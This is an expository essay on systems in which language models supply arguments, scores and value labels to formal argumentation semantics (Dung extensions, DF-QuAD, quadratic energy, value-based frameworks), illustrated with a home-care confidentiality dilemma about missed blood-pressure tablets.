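# Language Models That Supply Arguments for Formal Evaluation in Ethical Decisions

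## Arguments, attacks and what the language model supplies

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents a dispute as a set of arguments, records which arguments count against which, and calculates which ones hold up. For about thirty years, people mostly had to prepare the arguments by hand. Since 2024, several research groups have used language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to prepare the arguments, but have kept a fixed mathematical rule for the calculation.

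Most of these systems check factual claims, but the same approach can also be applied to ethical questions. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (2024) is a research roadmap for people and language models reasoning together about ethically significant decisions. Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), in *ArgLLM-App*, present a system that can be used for any yes-or-no decision, although the evidence they cite for the underlying method comes only from claim checking.

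### A request for confidence

A woman lives at home with the help of an AI care assistant. She is competent, meaning that she understands her situation and can make her own medical decisions. For two days she has skipped her blood-pressure tablets, and she asks the assistant not to tell her daughter.

A system of this kind starts from a root claim, the statement it has to decide, which here is "the assistant should tell the daughter". The argument that going without the tablets puts the woman's health at risk supports this claim. The argument that she is competent and asked for confidence attacks it. The claim, the two arguments and the links between them form an argument graph.

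Machine ethics researchers have discussed a similar case, the "Medication Dilemma", for years. In the version that *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates, a robot reminds a resident to take medicine, detects that the resident has not taken it, and must choose what to do next. It could, for example, report the incident at once to an offsite care worker. The resident's autonomy conflicts with their wellbeing. The home-care case adds an explicit request for secrecy, and the robot would be telling family rather than staff. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), a study of the views of residents, relatives and caregivers, concludes that a robot should keep its conversations with residents confidential and disclose nothing to third parties. This supports the attacking argument, but the conclusion is about conversations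 in general, and people may want an exception for a missed dose of medicine.

### Working out which arguments survive

The standard method comes from Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which tries to make precise the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". Dung opens with an argument between two people whose countries are at war. The first says the other's government is blocking negotiations because it does not recognise his own. The second replies that the first's government does not recognise his either. Neither can claim victory at this point, since both use the same reasoning. The first then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify his side's refusal, and he wins if nobody answers.

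Dung's abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation listing which argument attacks which. It is abstract because the calculation uses only the pattern of attacks, not the wording of the arguments. The calculation relies on four definitions.

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks any member.
- A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. (Dung says the argument is "acceptable with respect to" the set.)
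- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.
- The grounded extension is the set one reaches by starting with nothing, collecting every argument that the empty set defends, then every argument that this new set defends, and continuing until the set stops changing.

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, give a compact definition of the grounded extension of a finite framework. If Γ(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends, then E₀ = ∅ and Eₖ₊₁ = Γ(Eₖ), and the grounded extension is the first Eₖ that equals Eₖ₊₁.

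Dung's framework has attacks and no supports, so the root claim and the reason behind it have to go into one argument. Suppose a language model produces these three for the care case:

- H: the assistant should tell the daughter, because missing the tablets endangers her mother's health.
- R: the assistant should not tell her, because a competent patient has asked for confidence.
- P: the request does not cover missed doses, because the patient agreed in writing, when her care began, that her daughter would hear about them.

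P attacks R, and R attacks H. The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers. P is the only such argument, so E₁ = {P}. The set {P} still defends P, and it also defends H, because P attacks R, the only attacker of H. It does not defend R, because nothing in the set attacks P. So E₂ = {P, H}. A third round changes nothing, and the procedure stops. H is in the final set, so the verdict is to tell the daughter.

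Adding a fourth argument, D, "she withdrew that agreement last month", which attacks P, would reverse this result. The rounds now give {D}, then {D, R}, and H is out. The calculation also does not depend on whether the written agreement ever existed, so it would return the same definite answer if the language model had invented P.

### When two arguments attack each other

It is not obvious that the attack should run only from R to H. Each argument recommends an action that rules out the other's, so a language model asked whether they conflict could reasonably record an attack in both directions. Every argument would then have an attacker, so the empty set would defend none of them, and the procedure would stop at its first step with an empty grounded extension.

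Dung has a second, more permissive notion for such cases. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. {H} qualifies, because H's only attacker is R and H attacks R back. {R} qualifies for the same reason. {H, R} does not, because its members attack each other. So there are two preferred extensions, one in which the assistant tells the daughter and one in which it keeps quiet. Dung's own example is the "Nixon diamond", in which Nixon's being a Republican suggests that he was not a pacifist and his being a Quaker suggests that he was.

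The effect of the links on the care case is easy to tabulate.

| Attacks in the graph | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R attacks H | {R} | {R} | keep the confidence |
| H attacks R | {H} | {H} | tell the daughter |
| H and R attack each other | empty | {H} and {R} | none |
| H and R attack each other, P attacks R | {H, P} | {H, P} | tell the daughter |

The first three rows contain the same two arguments, word for word, and differ only in the direction of the arrows, so all the disagreement between the rows comes from whoever drew the arrows. The last row has the same structure as Dung's example of the warring countries.

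Dung also proved that this kind of deadlock cannot arise in a framework with no infinite chain of attacks. Such a framework has exactly one extension, which is both grounded and preferred. In a finite graph, the condition means that there are no loops. Some current systems rule out loops by design. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) allows only trees, in which every argument has a single path to the root claim and none leads back to itself. The method uses numerical strengths rather than Dung's extensions, but the restriction similarly ensures a single answer. The third row of the table therefore has no counterpart in such a system, which has to represent a real standoff between health and confidence as a number.

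### Values and strengths

The framework described so far treats all attacks as equally strong. Dung himself remarked that one attack may be more "deadly" than another. Two extensions of his framework address this limitation, and both matter for ethical decisions.

One approach attaches values to arguments. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019) uses a small moral dispute to show why this might be useful. Two friends, Emmanuel and Jeremy, pass a beggar asking for money. Emmanuel thinks people have a duty to give those in need what they ask for. Jeremy answers that money could harm the man and that food would be better. Emmanuel objects that food is no use if the man needs medicine or clothing, and Jeremy replies that food at least cannot hurt him. This reply defeats Emmanuel's objection, but the two opening arguments still attack each other, so two stable sets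 of arguments remain, one for giving money and one for giving food. Jeromela attributes the disagreement to the friends relying on different values, roughly duty and good consequences, and each ranking his own higher.

Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, starts from the same observation that in practical disagreements it is often impossible to show that either party is wrong. The strength of an argument depends on the social value it advances, so the framework labels each argument with a value, such as health or autonomy. An audience is anyone who holds a particular ranking of these values. As Atkinson and Bench-Capon summarize in *Value-based Argumentation*, an attack fails if the audience prefers the value of the attacked argument to that of its attacker. An audience that ranks autonomy first would keep the woman's secret, and one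 that ranks health first would not.

The other extension, the quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), lets arguments support as well as attack each other and gives each one a base score between 0 and 1. A formula, most often DF-QuAD, calculates an argument's final strength by raising or lowering its base score according to its supporters and attackers. The health argument can now support the root claim instead of being merged with it, while the request attacks the claim. The assistant tells the daughter if the claim's final strength passes a threshold.

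Whichever version a designer picks, the fixed rule that turns the graph into a result is called the semantics. The formal step is the part of the system that applies this rule.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers fit to an enormous quantity of text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Its output is fluent because the text it learned from is fluent. The output can vary between runs because the picking usually involves chance, and because a small change in the wording of the question shifts the probabilities. It can be wrong because nothing in this procedure compares a sentence with the facts, such as those in the patient's care file. An argument's conclusion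 is also not guaranteed to follow from its steps, which Freedman and colleagues stress as a reason not to rely on a model's written reasoning. Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024), in *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?*, make the related point that such models offer likely assertions rather than definite conclusions, and that the assertions may change from one instance to the next.

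There is some direct evidence of this for moral questions. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three models to reason within one ethical school at a time: deontology (which judges acts by rules), utilitarianism (which judges them by outcomes) or virtue ethics (which looks to character). Each model answered three differently framed questions about the same scenario. With the help of agents running on Google's Gemini model, the researchers translated the answers into logical statements about what is obligatory or permissible and counted the pairs that contradicted each other. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the scenario and the school.

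The top figure may be a poor guide to the strongest systems of 2026, because the models tested were small ones with openly available weights (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). The framings also introduced "slightly different moral tensions", so some of the apparent contradictions may be reasonable responses to a changed question. Still, the models wrote the kind of text that goes into an ethical argument graph, and their justifications could be well phrased without reflecting stable principles.

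### The model's part and the rule's part

A language model can supply up to five kinds of input to the formal step. In the care case they would look like this:

- the arguments, for instance "two days without the tablets puts her health at risk";
- the links, which record what attacks or supports what, and in which direction;
- the scores, say 0.8 for the health risk and 0.6 for the request;
- the value labels, health for the one and autonomy for the other;
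- the value ordering, which settles whether autonomy outranks health.

An ordinary program, not the language model, applies the semantics, and that program can be very short. Dung's version consists of two lines of logic: an argument is acceptable if nothing defeats it, and an acceptable argument defeats whatever it attacks. Dung divided an argumentation system into a unit that generates arguments and attacks and a unit that processes them. The language model now does the work of the first unit.

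Few systems take all five inputs from a model. Freedman and colleagues take the arguments, links and scores from one. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues want people to set the "value axioms" while the software connects claims to evidence. The care robot in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) uses no model-written arguments in its frailty tests. The caregiver and the care recipient, who may disagree about repeating a test, each select the arguments they agree with before the session. The robot's observations, such as a loss of balance, strengthen other arguments.

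The inputs can also depend on one another. In one of Han and colleagues' methods, designed for checking facts against retrieved documents, a model scores the credibility of each item, and when two items contradict each other, the higher-scoring one attacks the lower. If the scores are equal, neither attacks the other. With this method, a score of 0.61 against 0.60 would be enough to choose between the first two rows of the table above in the care case.

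The work is divided this way partly because formal argumentation offered transparent inference but needed hand-built knowledge bases, while language models could handle any text but reasoned in ways nobody could inspect. Vasileiou and colleagues describe the combination as "probabilistic content generation with deterministic inference". Castagna and colleagues had the more practical aim of improving a model's answers without the expense of retraining it.

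Freedman and colleagues also wanted explanations that reflect how the system actually reached its output, which a model's own account of its reasoning may not do. They wanted decisions to be contestable as well, meaning that a person can dispute a decision and change it in a predictable way. A user can argue with a chatbot, but its replies are partly random, so the objection may not have the intended effect. With a graph and a fixed rule, the user changes an argument or a score and the program recomputes the result. In an example from Vasileiou and colleagues, a system recommends a drug, a physician adds the argument that the patient has a contraindication, and the recommendation may be reversed.

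These reasons support making the inference reliable, but reliable inference does not improve the quality of the inputs. Vasileiou and colleagues themselves cite a study in which language models did well on separate argument-writing tasks but worse when the tasks were chained together, as writing, linking and scoring arguments are.

Some designs also leave the final answer to the model. The pipeline by Castagna and colleagues asks a model for three short replies and three supporting arguments for each, then asks it to find the conflicts. A solver computes the grounded extension, or a preferred one if the grounded extension is empty. The model then receives the surviving arguments as extra context and writes the final answer. Han and colleagues' fact-checking method also ends with a model, which receives all the evidence, marked to show which items the semantics accepted. A care assistant built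 this way could tell the daughter even if the formal step accepted R.

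## How a language model builds a scored argument graph

Freedman and colleagues' argumentative language model, or ArgLLM, judges a single claim in four steps. A language model writes arguments for and against the claim, and then a language model scores each argument. A formula combines the scores into one number for the claim, and a threshold turns that number into "true" or "false". The researchers tested the system on claims with an answer key, which they adapted from collections of common misconceptions, reasoning puzzles and medical board questions. The claim "The assistant should tell the daughter" has no answer key, which changes what some of the steps mean.

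### Writing the arguments

The designer first fixes the graph's depth, the number of links between the claim and the arguments furthest from it, and its width, the number of separate lines of argument that lead to the claim. At depth 1, the model in Freedman and colleagues' experiments writes one supporter and one attacker of the claim, which makes three arguments counting the claim. At depth 2, it also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those two, which makes seven.

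The prompt instructs the model to give a single short argument supporting or attacking the claim. The argument should address whether the claim is true. If the model finds no "valid and convincing" argument, it should return "N/A".

The "N/A" option discourages the model from padding the graph with bad arguments, but it also lets the model leave one side without an argument. The researchers also considered a prompt that casts the model as a professional debater who argues even against its own beliefs and returns "N/A" only if it is "truly unable" to think of anything. They chose the final wording by its average accuracy on 400 factual claims and report that results varied a lot between prompts. For an ethical question, a designer might well prefer the debater prompt, to see the best case for confidentiality even when the model rates that case as weak.

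Each request asks for either support or an attack, and the model's answer enters the graph as whichever was requested, regardless of its content. If the model answers a request for an attack with "her daughter already worries about her", which could equally count in favour of telling, the only safeguard is that the scoring step may give it a low score.

The model also needs the facts of the case. For the medical questions, Freedman and colleagues use a fixed template to put background information before the claim, and they assume this information is true. A care assistant would need similar background, with the name of the drug, the number of missed doses and the woman's request. The model would then treat a mistake in the care file as fact in every argument.

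### Scoring them

In the scoring prompt, the model has the role of an analyst. It receives one argument and the statement that the argument supports or attacks, and it should state its confidence, between 0% and 100%, that the argument makes a compelling case. It should consider how well the argument supports or refutes the statement and whether the argument is accurate and truthful. If it is unsure, it should lean towards moderate numbers. The percentage, converted to a decimal, is the argument's base score, so 80% becomes 0.8.

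A single number therefore has to reflect both whether an argument is true and how relevant it is. "Her daughter lives ten minutes away" may be true but have almost no bearing on whether to tell her. Han and colleagues separate the two in their method for debates. The argument's truth sets its base score, its relevance sets a weight on the link, and the formula multiplies them. With a truth score of 1 and a relevance of 0.2, the remark about her daughter would count for 0.2.

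The scoring prompt also leaves out the competing arguments, so the model scores each argument separately. If it gives 0.8 to the health risk and 0.7 to the request for confidence, it has not compared the two, but the formula uses the 0.1 difference as if it had.

Freedman and colleagues doubt that comparing such scores with human ratings would show whether the scores are any good, because people would probably disagree a great deal about the strength of any one argument. They prefer to use the scores for a task with right answers and see how often the verdicts are correct. That test is sensible for factual claims, but it isn't available for the care case, where people dispute the verdict for the same reasons that they dispute the scores.

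The claim also needs a base score. One option is a neutral 0.5, which leaves the result entirely to the arguments. The other is to ask the model how confident it is in the claim before it has seen any arguments, which generally gave better accuracy on factual claims. The base score can matter more than the arguments. In an illustration from the same work, the supporter scores 0.85, the attacker 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. The formula gives that result only if the claim started at about 0.7. From 0.5, it would have ended at about 0.58. In an ethical decision, an estimated base score is the model's moral opinion without reasons, so the calculations below start from 0.5.

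### The graph as a mathematical object

The scored graph is a QBAF, which has four components, ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩:

- A is a finite set of arguments, including the root claim.
- R⁻ is the set of attacks, each a pair of arguments in which the first attacks the second.
- R⁺ is the set of supports, also pairs. No pair is in both R⁻ and R⁺.
- τ is a function that gives every argument its base score, a number from 0 to 1.

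A leaf is an argument that nothing attacks or supports.

ArgLLMs allow only trees, so each argument has a single path to the root. An argument is a pro argument if that path contains an even number of attacks, and a con argument if the number is odd. An objection to the health argument is therefore a con argument, even though it doesn't attack the root directly, because its path consists of one attack and one support. An objection to the request for confidence is a pro argument because its path contains two attacks.

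### DF-QuAD

A gradual semantics is a rule that gives every argument in a QBAF a final strength between 0 and 1, written σ. ArgLLMs mainly use DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for decision support on "wicked" problems, which have no agreed formulation or clear right answer. Such problems are arguably closer to the care case than fact-checking is.

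Suppose an argument α has attackers with final strengths a₁, …, aₙ and supporters with final strengths s₁, …, sₘ. DF-QuAD first combines each side into one number:

vₐ = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ), or 0 if α has no attackers

vₛ = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₘ), or 0 if α has no supporters

It then moves the base score by the difference:

σ(α) = τ(α) − τ(α) · (vₐ − vₛ), if vₐ ≥ vₛ

σ(α) = τ(α) + (1 − τ(α)) · (vₛ − vₐ), if vₛ > vₐ

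The combining formula is the one for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. Two attackers of strength 0.5 combine to 0.75, and a third of the same strength raises this to 0.875, so each one adds less than the one before. An attacker of strength 1 brings the combined value to 1, and further attackers make no difference. The second pair of formulas moves the base score part of the way towards 0 or 1, so the result stays in that range.

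An argument's final strength depends on those of its attackers and supporters, so the program starts at the leaves, whose final strengths equal their base scores, and works towards the root.

### The care case in numbers

Suppose the model produces a depth-1 graph for "the assistant should tell the daughter". The supporter is the risk to the woman's health, with a score of 0.8. The attacker is her competent request for confidence, this time with a score of 0.7. Both are leaves, so vₛ = 0.8 and vₐ = 0.7. The supporters are ahead by 0.1, and the root moves up from 0.5:

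σ(root) = 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.55

This is above 0.5, so the verdict is to tell the daughter.

Now suppose the designer asks for depth 2. The model returns "N/A" for three of the four new requests, but it writes an attack on the health argument, "two missed doses of this drug carry little risk", and scores it 0.5. The health argument is no longer a leaf. It has one attacker and no supporters, so its strength falls:

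σ(health) = 0.8 − 0.8 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.4

At the root, the attacker is now ahead by 0.3:

σ(root) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.35

The assistant does not tell the daughter. An objection that the model rated at even odds was enough to reverse the decision, with all the original scores unchanged.

The position of the objection also matters. If the model had attached it to the root as a second attacker, the combined attack would have been 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the root would have ended at 0.475. The verdict would have been the same, but the margin much smaller. If the model had returned "N/A" when asked to attack the root claim, the health argument would have been the only one affecting the root, which would have ended at 0.9.

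Han and colleagues describe a similar case from real use, in which the task was to predict which side of a debate about performance-enhancing drugs in sport won over more of the audience. Two second-level rebuttals were that emotional anecdotes might not convert undecided listeners. The claim that the "For" side won scored 0.4918 without these rebuttals and 0.5261 with them, which gave the correct prediction.

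Freedman and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 without testing or tuning it. They considered it suitable for claim checking, where calling a true claim false is about as bad as calling a false one true. In the care case the two errors differ, because an assistant that stays silent can still tell the daughter tomorrow, but one that tells her can't take the information back. Freedman and colleagues return "true" only above 0.5, while *MArgE* (2025), which merges arguments from several models, describes the same pipeline as returning "true" at 0.5 or above. If the model scored both arguments 0.8, the result would be exactly 0.5, and whether the daughter is told would depend on which rule the code used. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) adds a third output, "uncertain", which a care assistant could treat as a reason to ask a person.

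### Quadratic energy, the main alternative

DF-QuAD is only one of several gradual semantics. The best-known rival in this literature is the quadratic energy model, which adds strengths up instead of multiplying. The "energy" at an argument is the sum of its supporters' strengths minus the sum of its attackers':

E(α) = (s₁ + … + sₘ) − (a₁ + … + aₙ)

A function h squashes the energy into the range from 0 to 1, and the result moves the base score up or down:

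h(x) = max(x, 0)² / (1 + max(x, 0)²)

σ(α) = τ(α) + (1 − τ(α)) · h(E(α)) − τ(α) · h(−E(α))

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example. The claim that a carbon tax reduces emissions starts with a score of 0.7. The supporting argument that the revenue can go into renewable energy scores 0.8, and the attacking argument that the tax raises costs for households scores 0.6. The energy, which is support minus attack, is 0.2, and the claim's final score is about 0.712. Under DF-QuAD, it would be 0.76.

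Squaring makes small differences smaller still, and this has a noticeable effect on the care case.

| Graph | Root under DF-QuAD | Root under quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Health 0.8, request 0.7 | 0.55 (tell) | 0.505 (tell) |
| The same, with an objection of 0.3 to the health argument | 0.43 (do not tell) | 0.501 (tell) |
| The same, with an objection of 0.5 to the health argument | 0.35 (do not tell) | 0.498 (do not tell) |

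In the middle row, the two rules give opposite verdicts on the same inputs. With the other scores unchanged, this happens whenever the objection scores between 0.125 and about 0.38. The rules also differ in how they weigh the number of arguments against their strength. Under DF-QuAD, one attacker scored 0.9 narrowly outweighs three supporters scored 0.5 each (the root ends at about 0.49), but under quadratic energy the supporters comfortably outweigh the attacker (0.63).

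When Freedman and colleagues replaced DF-QuAD with quadratic energy, overall accuracy barely changed. The choice of formula may therefore matter little on average but still decide a close case. I don't see a purely mathematical reason to prefer either formula in the care case, because the choice depends partly on the ethical question of whether several modest considerations should outweigh one serious one.

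The formulas also need either a graph without loops or a way to handle loops. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses only graphs without loops, because the closely related QuAD rule is guaranteed to converge only on such graphs. For graphs with loops, Han and colleagues use a continuous version of quadratic energy, in which each argument's strength starts at its base score and changes gradually until all the strengths stop changing.

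### A general scheme, and who makes the decision

Han and colleagues compared existing systems and found the same four stages in all of them:

1. Construction: the system forms arguments and determines which attack or support which.
2. Assessment: it assigns strengths, weights on links, or preferences between arguments.
3. Formal reasoning: a semantics computes final strengths or a set of accepted arguments.
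4. Decision: a fixed rule or a language model turns that result into an answer.

The table places four designs in this scheme, including the pipeline by Castagna and colleagues from the previous section.

| System | Construction | Assessment | Formal reasoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues | A model writes a tree of arguments | A model scores each argument | DF-QuAD | Threshold of 0.5 |
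| Han and colleagues, for debates | A model writes arguments from each speaker's point of view | Models score the arguments, the links and the root | DF-QuAD with weighted links | Threshold of 0.5 |
| Han and colleagues, for fact-checking | Retrieved passages serve as arguments, and a model finds contradictions | A model scores credibility | Grounded extension | Language model |
| Castagna and colleagues | A model writes replies, reasons and conflicts | None | Grounded or preferred extension | Language model |

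The last column matters most to someone who wants the system's verdict to follow from its own arguments. When the verdict depends on a threshold, it follows directly from the graph, and anyone with the scores can redo the sum. A language model that makes the final decision can reach a verdict that the accepted arguments don't support.

The formal step often gives the final model no useful advice. When Han and colleagues gave their fact-checking method ten retrieved items per claim, the grounded extension contained every item in 73% of cases on one dataset, 82% on another and 94% on a third. The grounded extension can only contain everything if the graph has no attacks, so in those cases the formal step had no conflicts to resolve and the final model answered from the evidence. One of their variants therefore uses the formal step's result only when it rejects at least one item.

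A designer could also replace the formula with a model that reads the whole graph, including the scores. Han and colleagues tried this on debates, and it did somewhat worse than DF-QuAD on the same arguments. For a care assistant, accuracy may matter less than whether people can check the decision. A family that complains about a disclosure can check a threshold rule by hand, but a model's reading of the graph is another judgment that someone has to question.

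### Graphs that come from texts

An ArgLLM writes its arguments from what the model learned in training and any background in the prompt. Argument mining instead extracts arguments from what people have said or written. In the care case, these sources might be the woman's conversation with the assistant, a note from her doctor and the care agreement. The claim that she agreed in writing to share information about missed doses would then need a supporting passage from one of them.

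Han and colleagues' method for debates partly solves this problem. A separate copy of the model represents each speaker, receives that speaker's statements, and writes one argument for or against the root. At depth 2, each copy writes one supporting and one attacking argument and chooses which first-level arguments they target. However, the copies may add reasons from the model's own knowledge, so an argument attributed to the woman could be one she never made. This matters more in a dispute over her confidentiality than in predicting who won a debate.

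Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, stay closer to the text. They built QBAFs from European Parliament debates of 2006–2008. The provisions under debate serve as roots with a base score of 0.5, and every argument from a speech gets a score of 0.2, a value that gave reasonable results in early trials. A language model labels pairs of statements as support, attack or neither. A speech can attack or support only the provisions and earlier speeches, so the graph has no loops.

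Labelling the pairs was hard even for people. Three coders with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs, with two coders on each pair, and agreed on 76.6% overall. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the final human labels 74% of the time, and the cheaper model that built the graphs matched them 68% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the coders' disagreement suggests that some pairs have no single correct label. One wrong label can change the decision. If a model labelled "two missed doses of this drug carry little risk" as support for the health argument, that argument would rise to 0.9, the root would end at 0.6 instead of 0.35, and the assistant would tell the daughter.

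Alfano and colleagues extract scores as well as links. A specially trained model marks the arguments in a debate, and a second model labels each pair as attack, support or unrelated. Their program reads the probability the second model gives each label. It records a link only if attack or support gets more than half the total, and uses the margin as the link's weight.

They also found that a model asked directly for argument strengths tends to give everything a similar score. In one debate the seven scores averaged 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.05. This is awkward for a method that depends on differences between scores. Their remedy adjusts each score by how predictable the argument's wording was, given the text before it:

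τ = τᵖ · (1 + m − m̄), cut off at 0 and 1

Here τᵖ is the score the model gave when asked, and m is the average log-probability of the argument's words, rescaled so that the least predictable argument in the debate gets 0 and the most predictable gets 1. The mean of m over all the arguments is m̄. The standard deviation in that debate rose to 0.2.

A wider spread doesn't show that the scores are better, though, and the researchers did not compare either set with human ratings of strength. Predictability also seems a doubtful guide to an argument's strength. "She withdrew that agreement last month" might be the decisive fact in the care case, but it could get a low score because nothing earlier in the conversation led up to it.

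Some systems start from documents instead of debates. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) converts ordinary prose into a graph without loops, and Han and colleagues mention ArgEval, a system that derives reusable graphs from policy documents. A care provider could in principle build one graph from its confidentiality policy, have staff correct it, and fill in the details for each resident.

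The quality of the graph depends on the text it is built from. Cunningham and colleagues built graphs from full debates and from model-written summaries of the same debates, and compared the strength of each provision. A call to continue a programme of better regulation scored 0.47 in the full debate, slightly more opposed than supported. It scored 0.89 in a summary by the smaller of two Claude models, because the summary kept three supporting points and only one opposing point. An assistant that worked only from a summary of the woman's conversations could lose her objections in the same way before the formula was applied.

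## Value labels and value orderings

DF-QuAD decides the care case by doing arithmetic on scores. Bench-Capon's 2003 value-based framework uses no scores but needs a value label on every argument and a ranking of the values, and a language model could supply both. Because labels are categories, a wrong one can change which attacks succeed, whereas a small error in a score changes the result slightly.

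Bench-Capon had in mind disputes in which nobody has the facts wrong. For example, some people want higher taxes to promote equality, and others want lower taxes to promote enterprise. Both sides can accept that either policy would work as promised and that equality and enterprise are both good, and still disagree about taxes. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain this with an idea from the philosopher John Searle. Beliefs have to fit the world, and since there is only one world, a factual question has a right answer. But when people act, they try to make the world fit what they want, and they can want different things without anyone being mistaken.

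### When an attack succeeds

A value-based argumentation framework has five components, ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩:

- AR and attacks are the arguments and attacks of a Dung framework. AR is finite, and no argument attacks itself.
- V is a set of values, with at least one member.
- val is a function that gives each argument exactly one value from V.
- P is the set of audiences, each of which has its own ranking of V.

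The framework distinguishes attacking an argument from defeating it. For an audience a, argument A defeats argument B if A attacks B and a does not prefer val(B) to val(A). An attack therefore also succeeds when both arguments have the same value or the audience has not ranked the two values.

To find the result for one audience, a program deletes the failed attacks and treats the rest as an ordinary Dung framework. If the audience ranks all the values, and no loop of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, there is exactly one extension, and it is non-empty. Every loop then contains an attack on an argument with a higher-ranked value than its attacker, and deleting that attack breaks the loop. The method can therefore accept arguments in standoffs where Dung's grounded semantics accepts none.

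Suppose the language model writes two short arguments for the care case, and each attacks the other:

- T: the assistant should tell the daughter, because she needs to know that her mother has stopped taking her tablets.
- N: the assistant should not tell her, because her mother asked it not to.

Suppose also that the audience ranks health first, autonomy second and family reassurance third. The table shows what happens under four sets of labels.

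| Label on T | Label on N | Attacks that succeed | Grounded extension | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| health | autonomy | T on N | {T} | tell the daughter |
| family reassurance | autonomy | N on T | {N} | keep the confidence |
| health | health | both | empty | none |
| responsibility (not in the ranking) | autonomy | both | empty | none |

The arguments, attacks and ranking are the same in every row, so the outcome depends on one label. None of these labels is absurd. The daughter may need to know because she would get her mother back on the tablets, which concerns health, or because the family relies on hearing when something is wrong, which is closer to reassurance. A model could even label N as health, on the grounds that patients who expect to be reported start hiding missed doses.

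Bench-Capon thinks that a loop of arguments with the same value is a sure sign of flawed reasoning, and that people should resolve such dilemmas before making practical arguments that depend on them. That seems too harsh for the third row. If the labels are right, both sides are appealing to the woman's health and disagree about whether telling the daughter would improve it. A nurse can probably answer that better than a ranking of values can, so the empty result would be a useful prompt to ask one.

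Factual arguments need a label too. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank first, because rejecting a fact for the sake of some other value would be wishful thinking. Suppose the objection from the previous section, "two missed doses of this drug carry little risk", attacks T, where T is labelled health and N is labelled autonomy. If the model labels the objection as fact, the objection defeats T, and the assistant keeps the confidence. If the model reads the objection as a point about the woman's right to judge her own risks and labels it autonomy, the attack fails for an audience that ranks health above autonomy, and the assistant tells the daughter. The fact label also creates a risk, because no audience's ranking can block an attack from a factual argument, even if the model invented the fact.

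### Arguments that every audience accepts

Much of the framework's appeal is that people who rank values differently can still agree on some conclusions. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, however they rank the values, and subjectively acceptable if only some do.

His main example comes from legal theory. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own, enters the house of another diabetic, Carla, while she is out, and uses some of hers. Argument A is that Hal was justified because he was saving his life. Argument B, which attacks A, is that it is wrong to infringe other people's property rights. Argument C, which attacks B, is that Carla's rights are intact if Hal compensates her. The value of A is life, and the value of B and C is property. For an audience that puts life first, B's attack on A fails. For an audience that puts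 property first, B's attack succeeds, but C defeats B, so both audiences accept A.

Similarly, the verdict in the care case can hold under every ranking of the values and still depend on a label the model chose. P, the argument from the woman's written agreement, here attacks N. If the model labels P as autonomy, since the agreement was her own choice, then P and N have the same value and P defeats N for every audience. T then has no surviving attacker, so all six rankings of the three values lead to telling the daughter. If the model labels P as family reassurance instead, the attack fails for any audience that ranks autonomy above reassurance, and an audience that puts autonomy first would keep the secret.

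### A wrong label, a wrong list, an unendorsed ordering

Atkinson and Bench-Capon tie a value to the content of an argument with a template called an argumentation scheme: in circumstances R, we should perform action A, to achieve new circumstances S, which will realise goal G, which will promote value V. For T, the goal could be that the mother restarts her tablets, which promotes health, or that the daughter can rely on hearing about problems, which promotes family reassurance. If a model has to write down the goal, a reader can check the value label against it.

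The scheme comes with seventeen critical questions, each of which suggests a way to attack an argument. One is whether the goal promotes the stated value. If it doesn't, the label is wrong. In the original framework, the label is taken as given. Verheij (2013), in *Arguments about Values*, proposed a formal language in which people can also argue about whether accepting an argument promotes a value, so that a label could be attacked like anything else in the graph.

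Sometimes no single label is right. T may promote both health and family reassurance, but the function val allows only one value per argument. *Preference-based argumentation: Arguments supporting multiple values* generalizes Bench-Capon's theory to remove this limit. If a designer keeps the original version, the model must choose one value for T, even though the argument doesn't determine which.

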